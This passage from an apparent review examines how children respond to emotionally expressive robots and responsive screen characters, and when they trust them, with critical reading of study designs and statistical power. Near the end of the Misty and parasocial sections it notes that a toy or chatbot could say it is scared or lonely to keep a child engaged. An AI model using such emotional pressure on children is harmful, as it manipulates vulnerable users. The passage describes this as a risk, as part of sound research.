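Children also use a robot's expression as information. In *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues (2025) asked 22 Parisian schoolchildren aged 6 to 11 to design a necklace with QTrobot, a 63 cm tall robot with a screen for a face. Each time a child held up a bead, an experimenter secretly triggered a wordless reaction from the robot. It showed happiness by smiling, raising its arms or both, and sadness by frowning, hanging and shaking its head with its arms lowered, or both. The child could then keep the bead or swap it.

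Each child took 12 turns, and the children followed the robot's cues 91% of the time. They kept 89% of the beads that made it smile or raise its arms and replaced 94% of those that made it look sad. Zibetti and colleagues expected face and body together to be more persuasive than either alone, but the children followed the robot in 92% of turns when it used only its face, 92% when it used only its body and 90% when it used both. The rates for face or body alone were already so high that combining them had little room to do better.

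The experiment had no comparison robot without emotional expressions, so it cannot show how much the expressions affected the children's responses. The children knew that they were making the necklace together, and the robot's reaction was the only sign of what it "wanted". The children might have followed a green or red light just as closely. Zibetti and colleagues call the work a pilot study and accept that the children may have been complying with a request or trying to please a partner they liked, without sympathizing with it.

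A museum experiment with another robot also suggests that children look to a robot's face for feedback. In *The effects of robot facial emotional expressions and gender on child-robot interaction*, Cameron, Millings and colleagues (2018) had 59 children, about seven and a half years old on average, play Simon Says with Zeno, a boy-like robot with motors under its soft rubber face. After each turn, Zeno said whether the child had been right. In one version it also looked happy or disappointed, and in the other its face stayed neutral.

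Children who played with the neutral robot typically looked at the experimenters for 5.7 seconds during the game, compared with 1.8 seconds for children whose robot showed emotion. Cameron and colleagues suggest that a smile or a disappointed look from the robot, Zeno, gave these children the confirmation they needed. Its expressions did not improve children's performance in the game once the researchers took age into account.

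### Boys and girls with Zeno

The museum experiment mainly tested whether an expressive face would make children smile more, stand closer and enjoy the game more. Across all the children, it did none of these. When Cameron and colleagues looked at boys and girls separately, the averages moved in opposite directions.

| | Boys, expressive Zeno | Boys, neutral Zeno | Girls, expressive Zeno | Girls, neutral Zeno |
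|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 17 | 19 | 11 | 12 |
| Happiness in the child's face (0–100) | 16.7 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| Enjoyment, out of 4 | 3.41 | 3.07 | 3.20 | 3.73 |
| Average distance from Zeno | 2.36 m | 2.65 m | 2.59 m | 2.45 m |

Boys looked much happier with the expressive robot, while girls reported enjoying it less. Both differences were significant, but the differences in distance were not.

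Cameron and colleagues offer two explanations. Children of this age tend to prefer playmates of their own sex, and a more lifelike face may have made Zeno seem more like a boy. Girls may also have felt shyer in front of an audience, and an expressive face could have made the game feel more like a public performance. The second explanation is supported by the fact that girls looked round at their parents more often than boys did, with both versions of the robot. A girl robot would make the first explanation easy to test, but the manufacturer had stopped making Zeno's female counterpart.

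It is too early to conclude that boys and girls need different robots. Children were assigned to a version of Zeno by day rather than at random. Those who came on the first day played with the expressive version and those who came on the second day played with the neutral one, so any other difference between the days could have affected the results. Children on the first day were also older, with an average age of 8.8 years compared with 6.5. Adjusting for age did not change the findings on happiness or enjoyment, but it cannot remove every other difference between the museum's visitors on the two days. The experimenter also knew which version each child was playing with, and one of the four groups had only 11 children.

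### When the robot responds to the child's feelings

Zeno reacted to right and wrong answers. A more ambitious design has the robot infer how the child feels and respond suitably, which engineers call empathic behaviour. Leite, Castellano and colleagues (2012) studied this with iCat, a chess-playing desktop robot from Philips with a movable face. Its software estimates from the child's face and the position on the board whether the child feels good or bad. The robot then changes its expression to match, and if the child seems unhappy, it may offer encouragement, advice or an easier game.

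Leite and colleagues found that empathic behaviour improved how children saw the robot. They warned that poorly chosen behaviour could have the opposite effect, and that the right amount of empathy seemed to depend on the situation and the child.

Their later work with iCat at a Portuguese primary school helps explain the warning. Sixteen children aged eight and nine played chess against the robot once a week for five weeks. They ranked praise as the kind of support they liked best, followed by emotional support, ahead of advice and practical help. The practical help included deliberately bad moves, meant to give a struggling child a chance, but children took these for mistakes. One could not understand why iCat had given up its queen. Seven of the 16 said the strangest thing about the robot was a stock joke about being lucky in love but unlucky in chess.

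The children found iCat about as engaging and helpful in the fifth week as in the first, which is encouraging because interest in robots often fades. But all of them played with the empathic version, so the team could only compare them with children from an earlier study. Other differences between the two studies may explain the result.

### A robot that is scared and asks for help

Most expressive robots in these experiments were cheerful or sympathetic. *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether children feel more connected to a robot that reveals a weakness by asking for their help, and whether it matters if the robot sounds upset. The study included 100 children aged 6 to 10 from the Chicago area and is the largest and best-designed experiment described here.

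Each child played a mining game on a tablet with Misty, a small wheeled robot with eyes on a screen. The child and robot took turns uncovering squares in search of gold. They had separate boards, so the child neither lost nor gained anything by helping the robot. The experimenter went to work in another part of the room. Misty ran without a hidden operator and used a language model to produce its replies.

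About every two minutes, the robot had a problem. Twice its camera stopped working, and twice it could not determine which square to choose. It either made a guess or asked the child for help, and it either stayed neutral or expressed fear or stress in its words, voice and eyes. Each child was randomly assigned to one of the four combinations. This two-by-two design can show whether the effect of emotion depends on whether the robot guesses or asks for help.

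All four versions told the child, "My camera is disconnected and I cannot see the game." The emotional ones said "Eek!" first. The table shows the rest of what the robot said and the children's average ratings, from 0 (no) to 3 (a lot).

| Version of the robot | What it said next | Closeness | Social support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, guesses | "But I will take a guess." | 2.40 | 2.38 |
| Neutral, asks for help | "Can you help me?" | 2.32 | 2.32 |
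| Emotional, guesses | "This makes me so scared. But I will take a guess." | 2.06 | 2.16 |
| Emotional, asks for help | "This makes me so scared. Can you help me?" | 2.56 | 2.58 |

Emotion alone had no reliable effect on closeness, which averaged 2.31 for the two emotional versions and 2.36 for the two neutral ones. Adding emotion lowered closeness by 0.34 when the robot guessed, but raised it by 0.24 when the robot asked for help. This interaction between emotion and the robot's behavior was statistically significant (p = 0.040).

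Neither of those two changes was significant by itself. But children felt closer to the emotional robot that asked for help than to the emotional robot that guessed (2.56 against 2.06, p = 0.011). Asking for help made no difference when the robot was neutral.

Flanagan and colleagues compare the emotional robot that guesses to a person who keeps complaining but never asks for support. A child who hears that a companion is scared and then sees it carry on alone has no way to act on that information, whereas a request gives the child a way to respond. This explanation is sensible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Even the lowest score, 2.06, is slightly above what the children called "a medium amount", so they hardly rejected the robot.

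When a neutral robot asked children for help, they got the same extra contact as with an expressive robot, but it did not make them feel closer. This counts against the simpler explanation that the extra contact alone made children feel close to the robot.

Social trust, measured by questions about whether the robot was honest and trustworthy, followed a different pattern. Children rated robots that asked for help higher (2.72) than robots that guessed (2.43), and emotion made no significant difference. A robot that admits it cannot see and asks for advice may seem more honest than one that guesses, whether or not it sounds frightened.

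Emotion did improve one result when the robot asked for help. Children wanted to play again more with the emotional robot (2.60) than with the neutral one (2.04), though the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.045). They were also less keen to play again with an emotional robot that guessed instead of asking (1.92).

Many other measures showed no difference between the versions. Children enjoyed the game equally and felt equally supported by the robot. They also cared to a similar degree when the experimenter said that the university might replace it. Similar numbers of children fetched the robot's charging pad at the end, and children drew themselves about as near to the robot. The drawing was a poor test because most children drew the game, which put everyone in the same position. Fetching the pad depended mostly on age.

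The children also did not think the emotional robot had more feelings. Of those with the emotional robot, 96% said it had been emotional during the game, compared with 29% of those with the neutral robot. But answers about whether the robot could have feelings or get upset were similar in all four groups. When the robot asked for help, 48% of children with the emotional robot offered some comfort, such as telling it to take a deep breath, compared with 24% with the neutral robot, a difference that was not significant. Almost all the children gave practical advice about which square to pick.

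The children, most of whom had well-educated parents, took part in a single session of about 15 minutes, so the results provide little evidence about lasting bonds. They felt closer to a friend (2.70) than to the robot (2.34 on average), and about as close to the robot as to a favourite toy. Still, the experiment shows how a designer could increase a child's wish to come back. A toy that says it is scared and needs the child would combine the two features that worked best here. A chatbot with a relational style does something similar when it says it cares about its user.

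### Why twenty children are too few

The many null results do not prove that expression has no effect on liking, trust or learning, because an experiment with about 20 children can easily miss a real effect.

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. Suppose that researchers put *n* children in each of two groups, one with an expressive robot and one with a plain robot. Even if the robots have exactly the same effect, the two averages will differ a little by chance. The typical size of this chance difference, measured in standard deviations, is

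√(2 ÷ *n*)

With 20 children, 10 in each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of about √(2 ÷ 10) = 0.45 standard deviations between the groups. A result is significant when the observed difference is at least about 1.96 times that, or 0.88 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a large effect. If emotional expression really raises closeness by half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5), a medium effect, the experiment will detect it only about one time in five.

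The same approximation, which slightly flatters the smallest samples, gives the following chances of success:

| True effect (*d*) | 20 children in all | 45 children | 100 children | Children needed per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 17% | 32% | 175 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 39% | 71% | 63 |
| 0.8 | 43% | 77% | 98% | 25 |

Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. If the true effect is 0.3, an experiment with 20 children can reach significance only if the observed effect is at least 0.88, almost three times the true size. The large differences that sometimes appear in small robot studies therefore deserve suspicion.

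Having every child meet both robots gives a better chance of detecting an effect than splitting the children into two groups, because each child serves as their own comparison. Even so, if a child's scores for the two robots are moderately related (a correlation of 0.5), a study of 18 children has only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a medium effect and about a 25% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3. More children would not remove a ceiling effect, which is why the video counts and retold stories are so useful.

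Flanagan and colleagues calculated in advance that 100 children would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a certain size, but the interaction they found was only about a third as large on the same measure. If the true interaction is as large as the one they observed, a repeat with another 100 children would detect it only slightly more than half the time.

The average effect on social trust in the meta-analysis by Stower and colleagues was smaller than any effect in the table. A simple comparison of an expressive and a plain robot would need about 350 children to detect an effect of 0.3 on closeness. The experiments with NAO, Tega, Zeno, QTrobot and Misty included 244 children in total.

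## Do characters on a screen affect children as robots do?

Screen characters affect children in many of the same ways as robots. Young children treat these characters as friends, and children talk and learn more when a character responds to what they say. In a hospital trial comparing a robotic bear with the same bear on a tablet, children enjoyed both about equally but were livelier with the robot. Some screen experiments are also larger than the robot ones. The main experiments with two cartoon characters, Dora and Elinor, included 463 children, almost twice as many as the five experiments with expressive robots.

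### How children befriend a character

Most American children form parasocial relationships with media characters and treat them as lifelike, trusted friends, according to Brunick, Putnam and colleagues. Psychologists distinguish these lasting bonds from parasocial interactions, which are one-way exchanges during a programme. In *Dora the Explorer*, for example, Dora asks the viewer a question, pauses and carries on as if she had heard the answer.

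Bond and Calvert surveyed parents of children aged up to eight and found three components in their answers about children's relationships with screen characters. Attachment is the comfort and security a child gets from the character, which is less than the full bond psychologists usually mean by the word. Personification is the child's tendency to give the character human qualities, and social realism is how real the character seems to the child.

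Children's own answers are harder to use. *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters*, by Calvert, Putnam and colleagues, reports that only one component, combining attachment and friendship, was consistent enough to measure in three- to six-year-olds. It covers whether the character is trustworthy, cute, a friend and someone who makes the child feel safe. Parents' estimates of how much their children liked Dora matched the children's answers about her only weakly, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.32 across three experiments. Even at 0.32, the parents' estimates account for only about 10% of the variation in the children's answers.

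In Bond and Calvert's survey, bonds with a character were stronger among children who saw it often, played with toy versions of it, responded to it during the programme and had parents who encouraged the relationship. A survey cannot show whether the bond or these experiences came first, since parents also buy toys of a character, such as Elmo, that their child already loves.

These bonds usually fade without much upset. *Children's Parasocial Breakups With Media Characters From the Perspective of the Parent* (Aguiar, Richards and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 138 parents, and 51% said that their child had "broken up" with a favourite character, typically after about two years. In another survey, by Bond and Calvert, parents most often explained these breakups by saying that the child had grown up, discovered other characters or become used to the old one.

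### Learning from a familiar character

Very young children often struggle to apply what they see on a screen to real objects, and a familiar character seems to help. Calvert and colleagues summarise three experiments in which toddlers watched a character put objects in order of size. In one, toddlers learned more from Elmo, the *Sesame Street* puppet, than from DoDo, an unfamiliar character. But Elmo may be more appealing than DoDo, so the other two experiments started with unfamiliar characters and made them familiar.

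Toddlers played with one of these characters for three months, either as a plush puppet or as an interactive toy with personalised features. They then watched the character demonstrate the task on a screen, and did better at the task than toddlers who had never seen the character. Those who had nurtured the toy most learned the most. This fits the idea that affection helps learning, although toddlers who nurture a toy more may also be more attentive or more advanced in general.

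### When Dora can hear the answer

Calvert and colleagues next tested a Dora who could reply. In three experiments, 217 children, nearly all aged four to six, helped her buy party supplies in a computer game. For example, three balloons rolled down a conveyor belt into a bag, followed by one more, and Dora asked what three and one make. A hidden experimenter chose her replies from a menu. If the child got the answer wrong, the balloons came down again more slowly. After another mistake, Dora counted along with the child, and finally her friend Boots, a monkey, gave the answer.

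Before playing, the children rated their attachment to Dora at about 3.5 out of 5 on average. Few parents named her as their child's favourite character, so most of these children were not devoted fans.

| Experiment | Children | Versions compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Responsive Dora only | Children who felt closer to Dora solved problems faster |
| 2 | 94 | Responsive Dora or a responsive narrator with no character | Equal speed in the game, but the Dora group later solved 0.49 more problems out of 4 with real objects |
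| 3 | 73 | Responsive Dora or a Dora who ignored the child's answers | The responsive-Dora group later solved 0.68 more problems out of 4 with real objects |

These results leave out children who answered every question correctly at the first attempt, because they already knew how to add one.

In the first experiment, children answered almost six seconds faster for each extra point of attachment. When Calvert and colleagues combined the children who played with the responsive Dora in the other two experiments, the difference was about 3.5 seconds per point. But children who like Dora may differ from other children in many ways, such as having watched more programmes that involve counting.

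The second experiment could have tested this, because half of the children heard only the narrator. If the bond speeds up learning, affection for Dora should do more for children who play with her than for those who do not. Calvert and colleagues analysed both groups together and found a link between affection and learning that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052), but they did not report whether it differed between the groups.

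In the same experiment, Dora's presence helped children apply the rule to stickers and crayons. However, the narrator had a different voice and a slightly different script, and no group played with an unfamiliar cartoon character, so the benefit could come from affection for Dora, familiarity or simply having a figure to look at.

The third experiment gives better evidence that the replies mattered, because Dora appeared in both versions. Children answered 92% of her maths questions when she responded and 70% when she did not. Calvert and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the benefit came from this extra talk. The method multiplies the effect of the responsive version on talking by the link between talking and later success:

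0.19 × 1.32 ≈ 0.25

Here 0.19 is the increase in the proportion of maths questions answered, after adjustment for small talk, and 1.32 is how many more problems a child who answered every question would solve than a child who answered none. The responsive version raised the later score by 0.65 problems in this analysis, so talking accounts for somewhat more than a third of the benefit. That share is uncertain because more able children may also talk more. The rest may come from corrections and extra practice, since the responsive game lasted 9.7 minutes on average and the other lasted 7.2.

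Dora also made small talk, asking children their age and their favourite colour of balloon, but answering these questions did not predict faster or better maths in any of the experiments. Calvert and colleagues suggest that small talk may matter more with an unfamiliar character. They cite a study in which African American seven- to nine-year-olds reasoned better about science with an unfamiliar virtual classmate when it used their dialect for small talk.

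### From a hidden operator to software

In *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues replaced the hidden experimenter with software. They studied 246 children at a school in the western United States, mostly aged four to seven and nearly all Hispanic or Latino. Each child watched two 11-minute episodes of the science cartoon *Elinor Wonders Why* in one of three randomly assigned versions.

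In the responsive version, Elinor asked about ten questions per episode, such as how she had made her cardboard car go faster. Software turned the child's answer into text, matched it to one of several prepared categories and played the corresponding reply. If the child answered wrongly, Elinor might offer a choice between the car's new colour, its cupholder and its streamlined shape. In the second version, she asked the same questions but waited ten seconds and gave a generic reply whatever the child said. The third version was the ordinary broadcast.

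| Version | Children | Science score, out of 45 | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, no questions | 86 | 25.1 | – |
| Questions with generic replies | 79 | 26.9 | 69% |
| Questions with responsive replies | 81 | 28.4 | 78% |

After adjusting for age, language and earlier science knowledge, Xu and colleagues found that children who watched the responsive version scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who watched the broadcast. Children who heard questions with generic replies scored 0.17 higher. About half of the benefit came from the questions and half from the responsive replies. The benefit of the responsive replies is less certain, because the difference between the two versions with questions was barely significant (p = 0.046) and lost significance (p = 0.06) when Xu and colleagues included four children with very low scores whom they had excluded.

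Responsive replies also kept children talking. The two groups were about equally likely to answer Elinor's first question. After that, the odds of an answer rose by about 5% with each question when she responded to the child, and fell slightly when she did not. Timing alone may explain some of this. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment with *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse* in which children answered 35% of Mickey's questions when he waited ten seconds before praising them, and 73% when a hidden experimenter triggered the praise as soon as each child finished speaking.

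Xu and colleagues suggest that children may also try harder because they feel connected to a character who responds, but they did not measure the bond with Elinor. Her hints are a simpler explanation. Children answered correctly 45% of the time at the first attempt and 54% after Elinor's help, compared with 41% in the version with generic replies. The experiments with Dora and Elinor are therefore good evidence that contingent replies, which depend on what the child says, improve learning. The evidence that the bond itself improves learning is weaker, and the best of it comes from toddlers.

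Dora and Elinor spoke only lines that adults had written. Xu has since worked on another AI-assisted cartoon. Researchers again wrote the dialogue to fit each episode's learning goals, according to the University of Michigan. Xu and colleagues think it may be too early to use generative AI widely in children's programmes. Fluffo, the animated red panda, did improvise, but Kim and colleagues studied what children believed about it and did not study learning or attachment.

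### The same bear as a robot, on a tablet and as a plush toy

To find out whether a physical body matters, researchers need to give children the same character in different forms. In *Social Robots for Hospitalized Children*, Logan (2019) randomly assigned 54 hospital patients aged 3 to 10 to meet a robotic teddy bear called Huggable, a version of the bear on a tablet, or a plush bear that a staff member held and moved.

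Each session lasted 30 minutes. According to Boston Children's Hospital's *‘Huggable,’ a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress*, staff who specialise in helping children cope with hospital spoke for the robot in a childlike voice, while engineers controlled its movements. The robot told jokes, sang nursery rhymes and played "I Spy".

Of the children who met the robot, 93% called it fun and 92% wanted to play with it again. The tablet bear did about as well, but the figures for the plush bear were 75% and 63%. Children who met the robot also reported more positive feelings than those who met the plush bear. In the videos, children made the most joyful remarks with the robot, fewer with the tablet bear and the fewest with the plush bear. Skin conductance and other possible signs of stress, recorded by wristbands, did not differ significantly between the three groups.

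*Huggable* (2018) analysed transcripts of children's speech and recordings of their movements. Boston Children's Hospital reports that, in these earlier findings, children were more engaged and more physically active with the robot than with either of the other bears. As with the expressive robots, the differences were clearer in what children did than in how they rated the experience.

The results probably make the robot look somewhat better than it was. The team excluded five of the 18 children assigned to it because of technical problems, trouble with the wristbands or fear of the robot, and a child's fear is an important result. With 13 children left, the gap between 93% and 75% amounts to two or three children. The person animating the plush bear was in the room, so the bear differed from the robot in more than its body. The tablet is therefore the fairer comparison, and children enjoyed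 it about as much as they enjoyed the robot.

Skilled adults chose the words and movements in all three groups. Emond, an outside expert whom Rapaport interviewed, pointed out that some outcomes improved even with the plush bear, and that the trial cannot show whether a robot works better than an ordinary visit from a person.

Physical robots also have a modest advantage in research outside hospitals. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) reviews 65 studies of people's responses to different embodiments. According to the review, earlier work suggests that a physical body can make interactions more engaging and enjoyable. However, gestures and facial expressions also help keep people engaged with characters on a screen. A robot's distinctive advantage is that it shares the user's space. Several children hugged Huggable or offered it a pillow, which is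 harder to do with a bear on a screen.

Physical presence may matter most to toddlers. Reading Rockets' *Let's Chat* describes an experiment in which an adult taught 176 children aged 24 or 30 months the name of an unfamiliar object. The adult was either in the room or on a screen, and either responded to the child or followed a script. Both age groups learned from the responsive adult in the room, and the older group also learned from the unresponsive one, as the World Economic Forum (2019) reports. Neither group learned from video, even when the adult on the screen responded. Calvert and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which toddlers did learn from responsive video chat, so the evidence is mixed. Both experiments used human speakers, so they do not show that a robot would teach toddlers better than a cartoon.

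### What changes when the character answers

Some of what psychologists know about television characters probably applies to characters that respond to children. Repeated contact, toys and encouragement from parents are likely to strengthen the bond with either kind, and a company that lets children talk with a character they already love would have their affection from the start. An AI toy also lets a child hold the character that replies.

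The word "parasocial" has begun to include these products. *From virtual attachments to real-world fertility desires* (2026) notes that the Cambridge Dictionary added artificial intelligence to its definition in September 2025. But older research on parasocial relationships describes characters who do not know that a particular child exists. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* (2026) explains that media figures generally cannot address each fan individually, whereas a chatbot has a separate conversation with each user. AI companions that imitate fictional characters also talk with each user individually.

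The biggest difference may be in how these bonds end. Children leave television characters when they grow up or get bored, and the programme does nothing to stop them. A character that runs on a language model could adapt its conversation as the child gets older, mention last week's football match and keep producing new stories, so the bond may last longer than the typical two years. The Dora and Elinor experiments were too short to test this, because children spent only about ten minutes with Dora and watched two episodes with Elinor. When the child wants to stop, a chatbot can also say that it will be lonely and ask the child to stay, whereas a cartoon says goodbye at the end of every episode.

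## When do children trust an agent?

Children tend to believe an agent that has been right before and seems to pay attention to the conversation and be able to think. They call a robot that seems to have feelings nice, but from about age seven they prefer to get facts from one that seems to think. There is little evidence that warmth alone makes children believe wrong answers. But children sometimes go along with robots that are obviously wrong, and an apology can keep some of them trusting a robot that makes repeated mistakes.

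A child can trust an agent to be accurate (competence trust) without trusting that it has good intentions (social trust). Yet several studies ask only whether a child "trusts" the robot, which leaves the child to decide what the question means.

### Do human-like robots win more trust?

For their meta-analysis, Stower and colleagues screened 414 papers and found 20 studies whose results they could combine. The children were aged 3 to 17, and a typical session with the robot lasted 17 minutes. Because the studies compared very different things, the team labelled one side of each comparison more human-like and the other more robot-like. The more human-like side could be a robot that behaved more sociably, a robot with a more human body or an actual person. Robots that made mistakes also counted as more human-like, because adults tend to see them that way.

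In the table, a positive effect means that children gave the human-like version a higher score.

| Outcome | Analysed | Effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social trust | Alone | 0.18 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Competence trust | Alone | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |
| Social trust | With competence trust | 0.18 | −0.05 to 0.40 |
| Competence trust | With social trust | −0.26 | −0.45 to −0.07 |
| Liking | With social trust | −0.54 | −1.00 to −0.09 |

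The interval shows which true effects fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, human-like features may make no difference.

Stower and colleagues see tentative evidence in the fourth row that human-like features lower competence trust. They suggest that a human-like robot may raise expectations and then disappoint them, or that children associate a machine-like appearance with a machine's intelligence. But when they analysed competence trust alone, the effect was positive, though not significant, and including social trust in the same analysis should not reverse its direction.

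The most likely cause is one extreme result about robots that make mistakes. In the first analysis, such mistakes raised competence trust by 1.80 standard deviations. In the combined analysis, the increase was only 0.20 and the results varied much less overall, so the extreme result was probably no longer included. That result is also strange, because only two of the studies measured competence trust after a robot's errors. Stower and colleagues themselves say that one found no consistent difference and the other found that a robot lost credibility when its hint was wrong.

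The estimated effect of human-like features on social trust was larger when researchers recorded behaviour, such as how much a child revealed to the robot (0.27, −0.03 to 0.57), than when they asked children directly (0.12). Neither effect was statistically significant, and the second was further from significance. The difference would fit the experiments on emotional expression, where children's behaviour changed more than their ratings. However, the gap of 0.15 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.20, so it could easily be chance.

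In studies that compared a robot with a person, children liked the robot more by about one standard deviation. This difference in liking mostly reflects how much children enjoy robots. The person was often an adult interviewer whom the child had just met, so the comparison favored the talking robot.

### A nice robot and a clever robot

A robot that shows emotion may also seem more intelligent, so it is hard to tell which quality children are responding to. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, avoided this problem by describing the robots' abilities to children instead of having the robots display them. Across three studies, 287 children aged six to nine saw pictures of NAO robots that were identical except for colour.

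An experimenter described four robots to children. One had a mind, so it could remember things, make choices and talk to others. Another had a heart, so it could feel happy, sad or loving and knew "what's nice and what's mean". A third had a body that could feel hunger, pain and tiredness, and the last had none of these abilities. In the second study, the experimenter also told 96 children what each robot could not do and checked that they had understood. The children then rated the robots from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

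| Robot | Nice | Smart | Want to learn from it | Want to be friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Heart | 2.45 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.98 |
| Body | 2.02 | 1.34 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
| None | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.27 |

The children rated the feeling robot as the nicest and the thinking robot as the smartest. They preferred to learn from the thinking robot but were equally willing to befriend either. The feeling robot's description contained the word "nice", so the children may simply have been repeating it. They rated the robot's niceness similarly whether the question came early or late, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

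These ratings show some *halo effect*, the tendency to assume that someone with one good quality has others too. The children had just heard that the robot with a body could not understand anything, yet they rated it smarter than the robot with no abilities (1.34 against 0.79). The effect was probably stronger among the youngest, because only children of about seven and older reliably rated the feeling robot as nicer than the thinking one and the thinking robot as smarter than the feeling one.

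The third study tested whether these opinions affected which robot children followed. Half of the 96 new children heard two robots give different names for an unfamiliar object and decided which name was right. The other half heard that two robots had given different numbers of cookies, toys or stickers to children who had none, and chose which robot to copy.

From the age of seven and a half, children chose the thinking robot's name for the object over the feeling robot's more than 63% of the time. In the sharing task, they showed no clear preference between the two at any age. Across both tasks, children chose the feeling robot over the robot with a body only 52% of the time, which was not a clear preference either. Being the nicest therefore gave a robot no detectable influence over what children believed or how they said they would share.

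But the sharing task was a weak test of social trust. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi did not say how many cookies each robot had given, so the children had little to judge by, and nobody asked whether a robot would keep a promise. This study also used the earlier descriptions, which did not mention what each robot lacked. Some children may have assumed that a robot that could love could also think, which would have made the preference for the thinking robot look smaller than it was.

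### How a robot earns belief and loses it

Outside a laboratory, children are rarely told what a robot can do, so they have to judge from how it acts, including whether it seems to pay attention. *Young children treat robots as informants* (Breazeal, Harris and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 17 American children aged three to five talked about animals with two fluffy robots called DragonBots. One robot looked at whoever was speaking. The other made about as many movements but looked in random directions except when it was speaking.

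The children then saw an animal they could not name and chose which robot to ask. Fourteen chose the attentive one. When the two robots gave different names, 11 children accepted the attentive robot's answer, three accepted the other's and three accepted neither. The preference for asking the attentive robot was statistically significant, but the preference for believing it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

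The children showed no sign of liking the attentive robot more. They gave the two robots almost the same number of stickers, and most wanted to play with both again "a lot". They also remembered about as many facts from each. A robot's attention may therefore make it seem a better source of information without making children like it more, although 17 children are too few to rule out a difference in liking.

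Children also trust an agent more when it has been accurate before, at least if it seems to have a mind. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes two studies of three-year-olds by psychologists Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman. In the first, 60 children watched a video of two NAO robots playing the naming game used to measure competence trust. The children preferred the new names given by the robot that had been accurate, and this preference was stronger among those who thought the robots could think and decide for themselves.

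The second study replaced the robots with faceless machines that looked like plastic sea urchins and spoke in the same robotic voice. The 47 children noticed which machine was accurate but did not consistently believe that machine afterwards. Brink and Wellman conclude that young children need to see some mind in a device before they use its past accuracy to judge it. This is plausible, but the machines also never interacted with the woman in the video and spoke only when a hand pulled a string, so the children may have thought of them as noisy toys rather than as sources of information.

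Young children may be less forgiving of a robot than of an adult. In *Do children really have a trust bias?*, Li and Yow showed 120 children aged three and a half to five and a half either a robot or a person. The children rejected new words from a robot that had been wrong before, but not from a person who had been wrong. Yet young children may side with a robot when it disagrees with a person. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports this preference among children aged three to six, who also favoured the robot for friendship and for sharing secrets. Both results could be true if children trust a robot at first but lose that trust sooner when it makes mistakes.

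*Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) examined how children gain, lose and regain trust in a partner. In a game, 94 Italian children aged three, five, seven and nine guessed which of two boxes hid a doll. Each child played once with a person and once with the robot NAO, and the partner always guessed first. Initially, the partner was always right. Once the child had copied three guesses in a row, or after ten turns, the partner began to guess wrong. Once the child had stopped copying, or after another ten turns, the partner began to guess right again.

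Children trusted the person and the robot to a similar degree, even though they attributed more mental abilities to the person. With both partners, trust was harder to rebuild than to gain. Trust, scored from 0 to 8, was 1.19 points lower after a run of wrong guesses than at the start. Three-year-olds were the most trusting, scoring 2.64 points higher than nine-year-olds.

When Di Dio and colleagues adjusted for how well the children understood false beliefs, seven-year-olds trusted the robot more than the person by 1.33 points. Three-year-olds trusted the person more by 1.04 points, but that difference is too uncertain to rely on (standard error 0.67).

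Children who understood false beliefs were generally less inclined to follow their partner. They may have realised that the partner had not seen where the doll was and could only guess. Age may explain part of this link, because older children understand false beliefs better and followed their partner less. The game is also a limited test of competence trust, because a child who copied the partner may have thought it was lucky rather than knowledgeable.

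The team also tested whether children who felt secure with their parents trusted a new partner more readily. Each child looked at pictures of a child being separated from a parent, then said how the pictured child felt and what that child would do. Among the 17 three-year-olds with complete results, those whose answers suggested more secure attachment kept following a person for longer after the guesses turned wrong (a correlation of 0.58). For the robot, the correlation was weaker (0.27) and not significant.

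Di Dio and colleagues provide weak evidence that a child's attachment history affects trust in robots. They calculated 120 correlations between attachment and trust, about six of which would be significant by chance alone. Nine were significant, and only one of those involved the robot.

### Going along with a wrong answer

A child can follow an agent without believing it. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors all gave the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but people went along with the group on about a third of these trials. They did so less often when they could write their answers privately, which suggests that many of those who went along aloud knew the answer was wrong.

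In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) replaced the actors with three NAO robots. The researchers tested 43 British children aged seven to nine, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. The robots answered before the child and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials.

According to the University of Plymouth, the children scored 87% when alone and 75% with the robots. When the robots and the child were both wrong, the child gave the same answer as the robots 74% of the time. With two wrong lines to choose from, random mistakes would have matched only about half the time. The children did no worse when the robots answered correctly, so distraction alone does not explain the lower score.

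Unlike the children, the 60 adults in Vollmer and colleagues' study were not detectably affected by a group of three robots. Three human actors did make the adults less accurate, and 83% of their wrong answers matched the group's. None of the children took the test with other children, so the study cannot show whether robots influence a child more or less than classmates would.

The influence may also have come from the adult in the room. The experimenter spoke to the robots as if they were taking part, made eye contact with them and had them answer first. A child might reasonably have concluded that the adult took the robots' answers seriously. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that it would still be pressure exerted through robots. Similarly, at home, a child could take a parent's gift of a talking toy as an endorsement of what the toy says.

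These robots blinked, moved slightly and sometimes looked at the child after answering, but they did not comfort, praise or plead with the children. The experiment therefore shows that robots can influence children without being warm, but it did not test whether warm robots would influence them more. No one asked the children afterwards, in private, which line they really thought was correct.

### Telling a robot a secret

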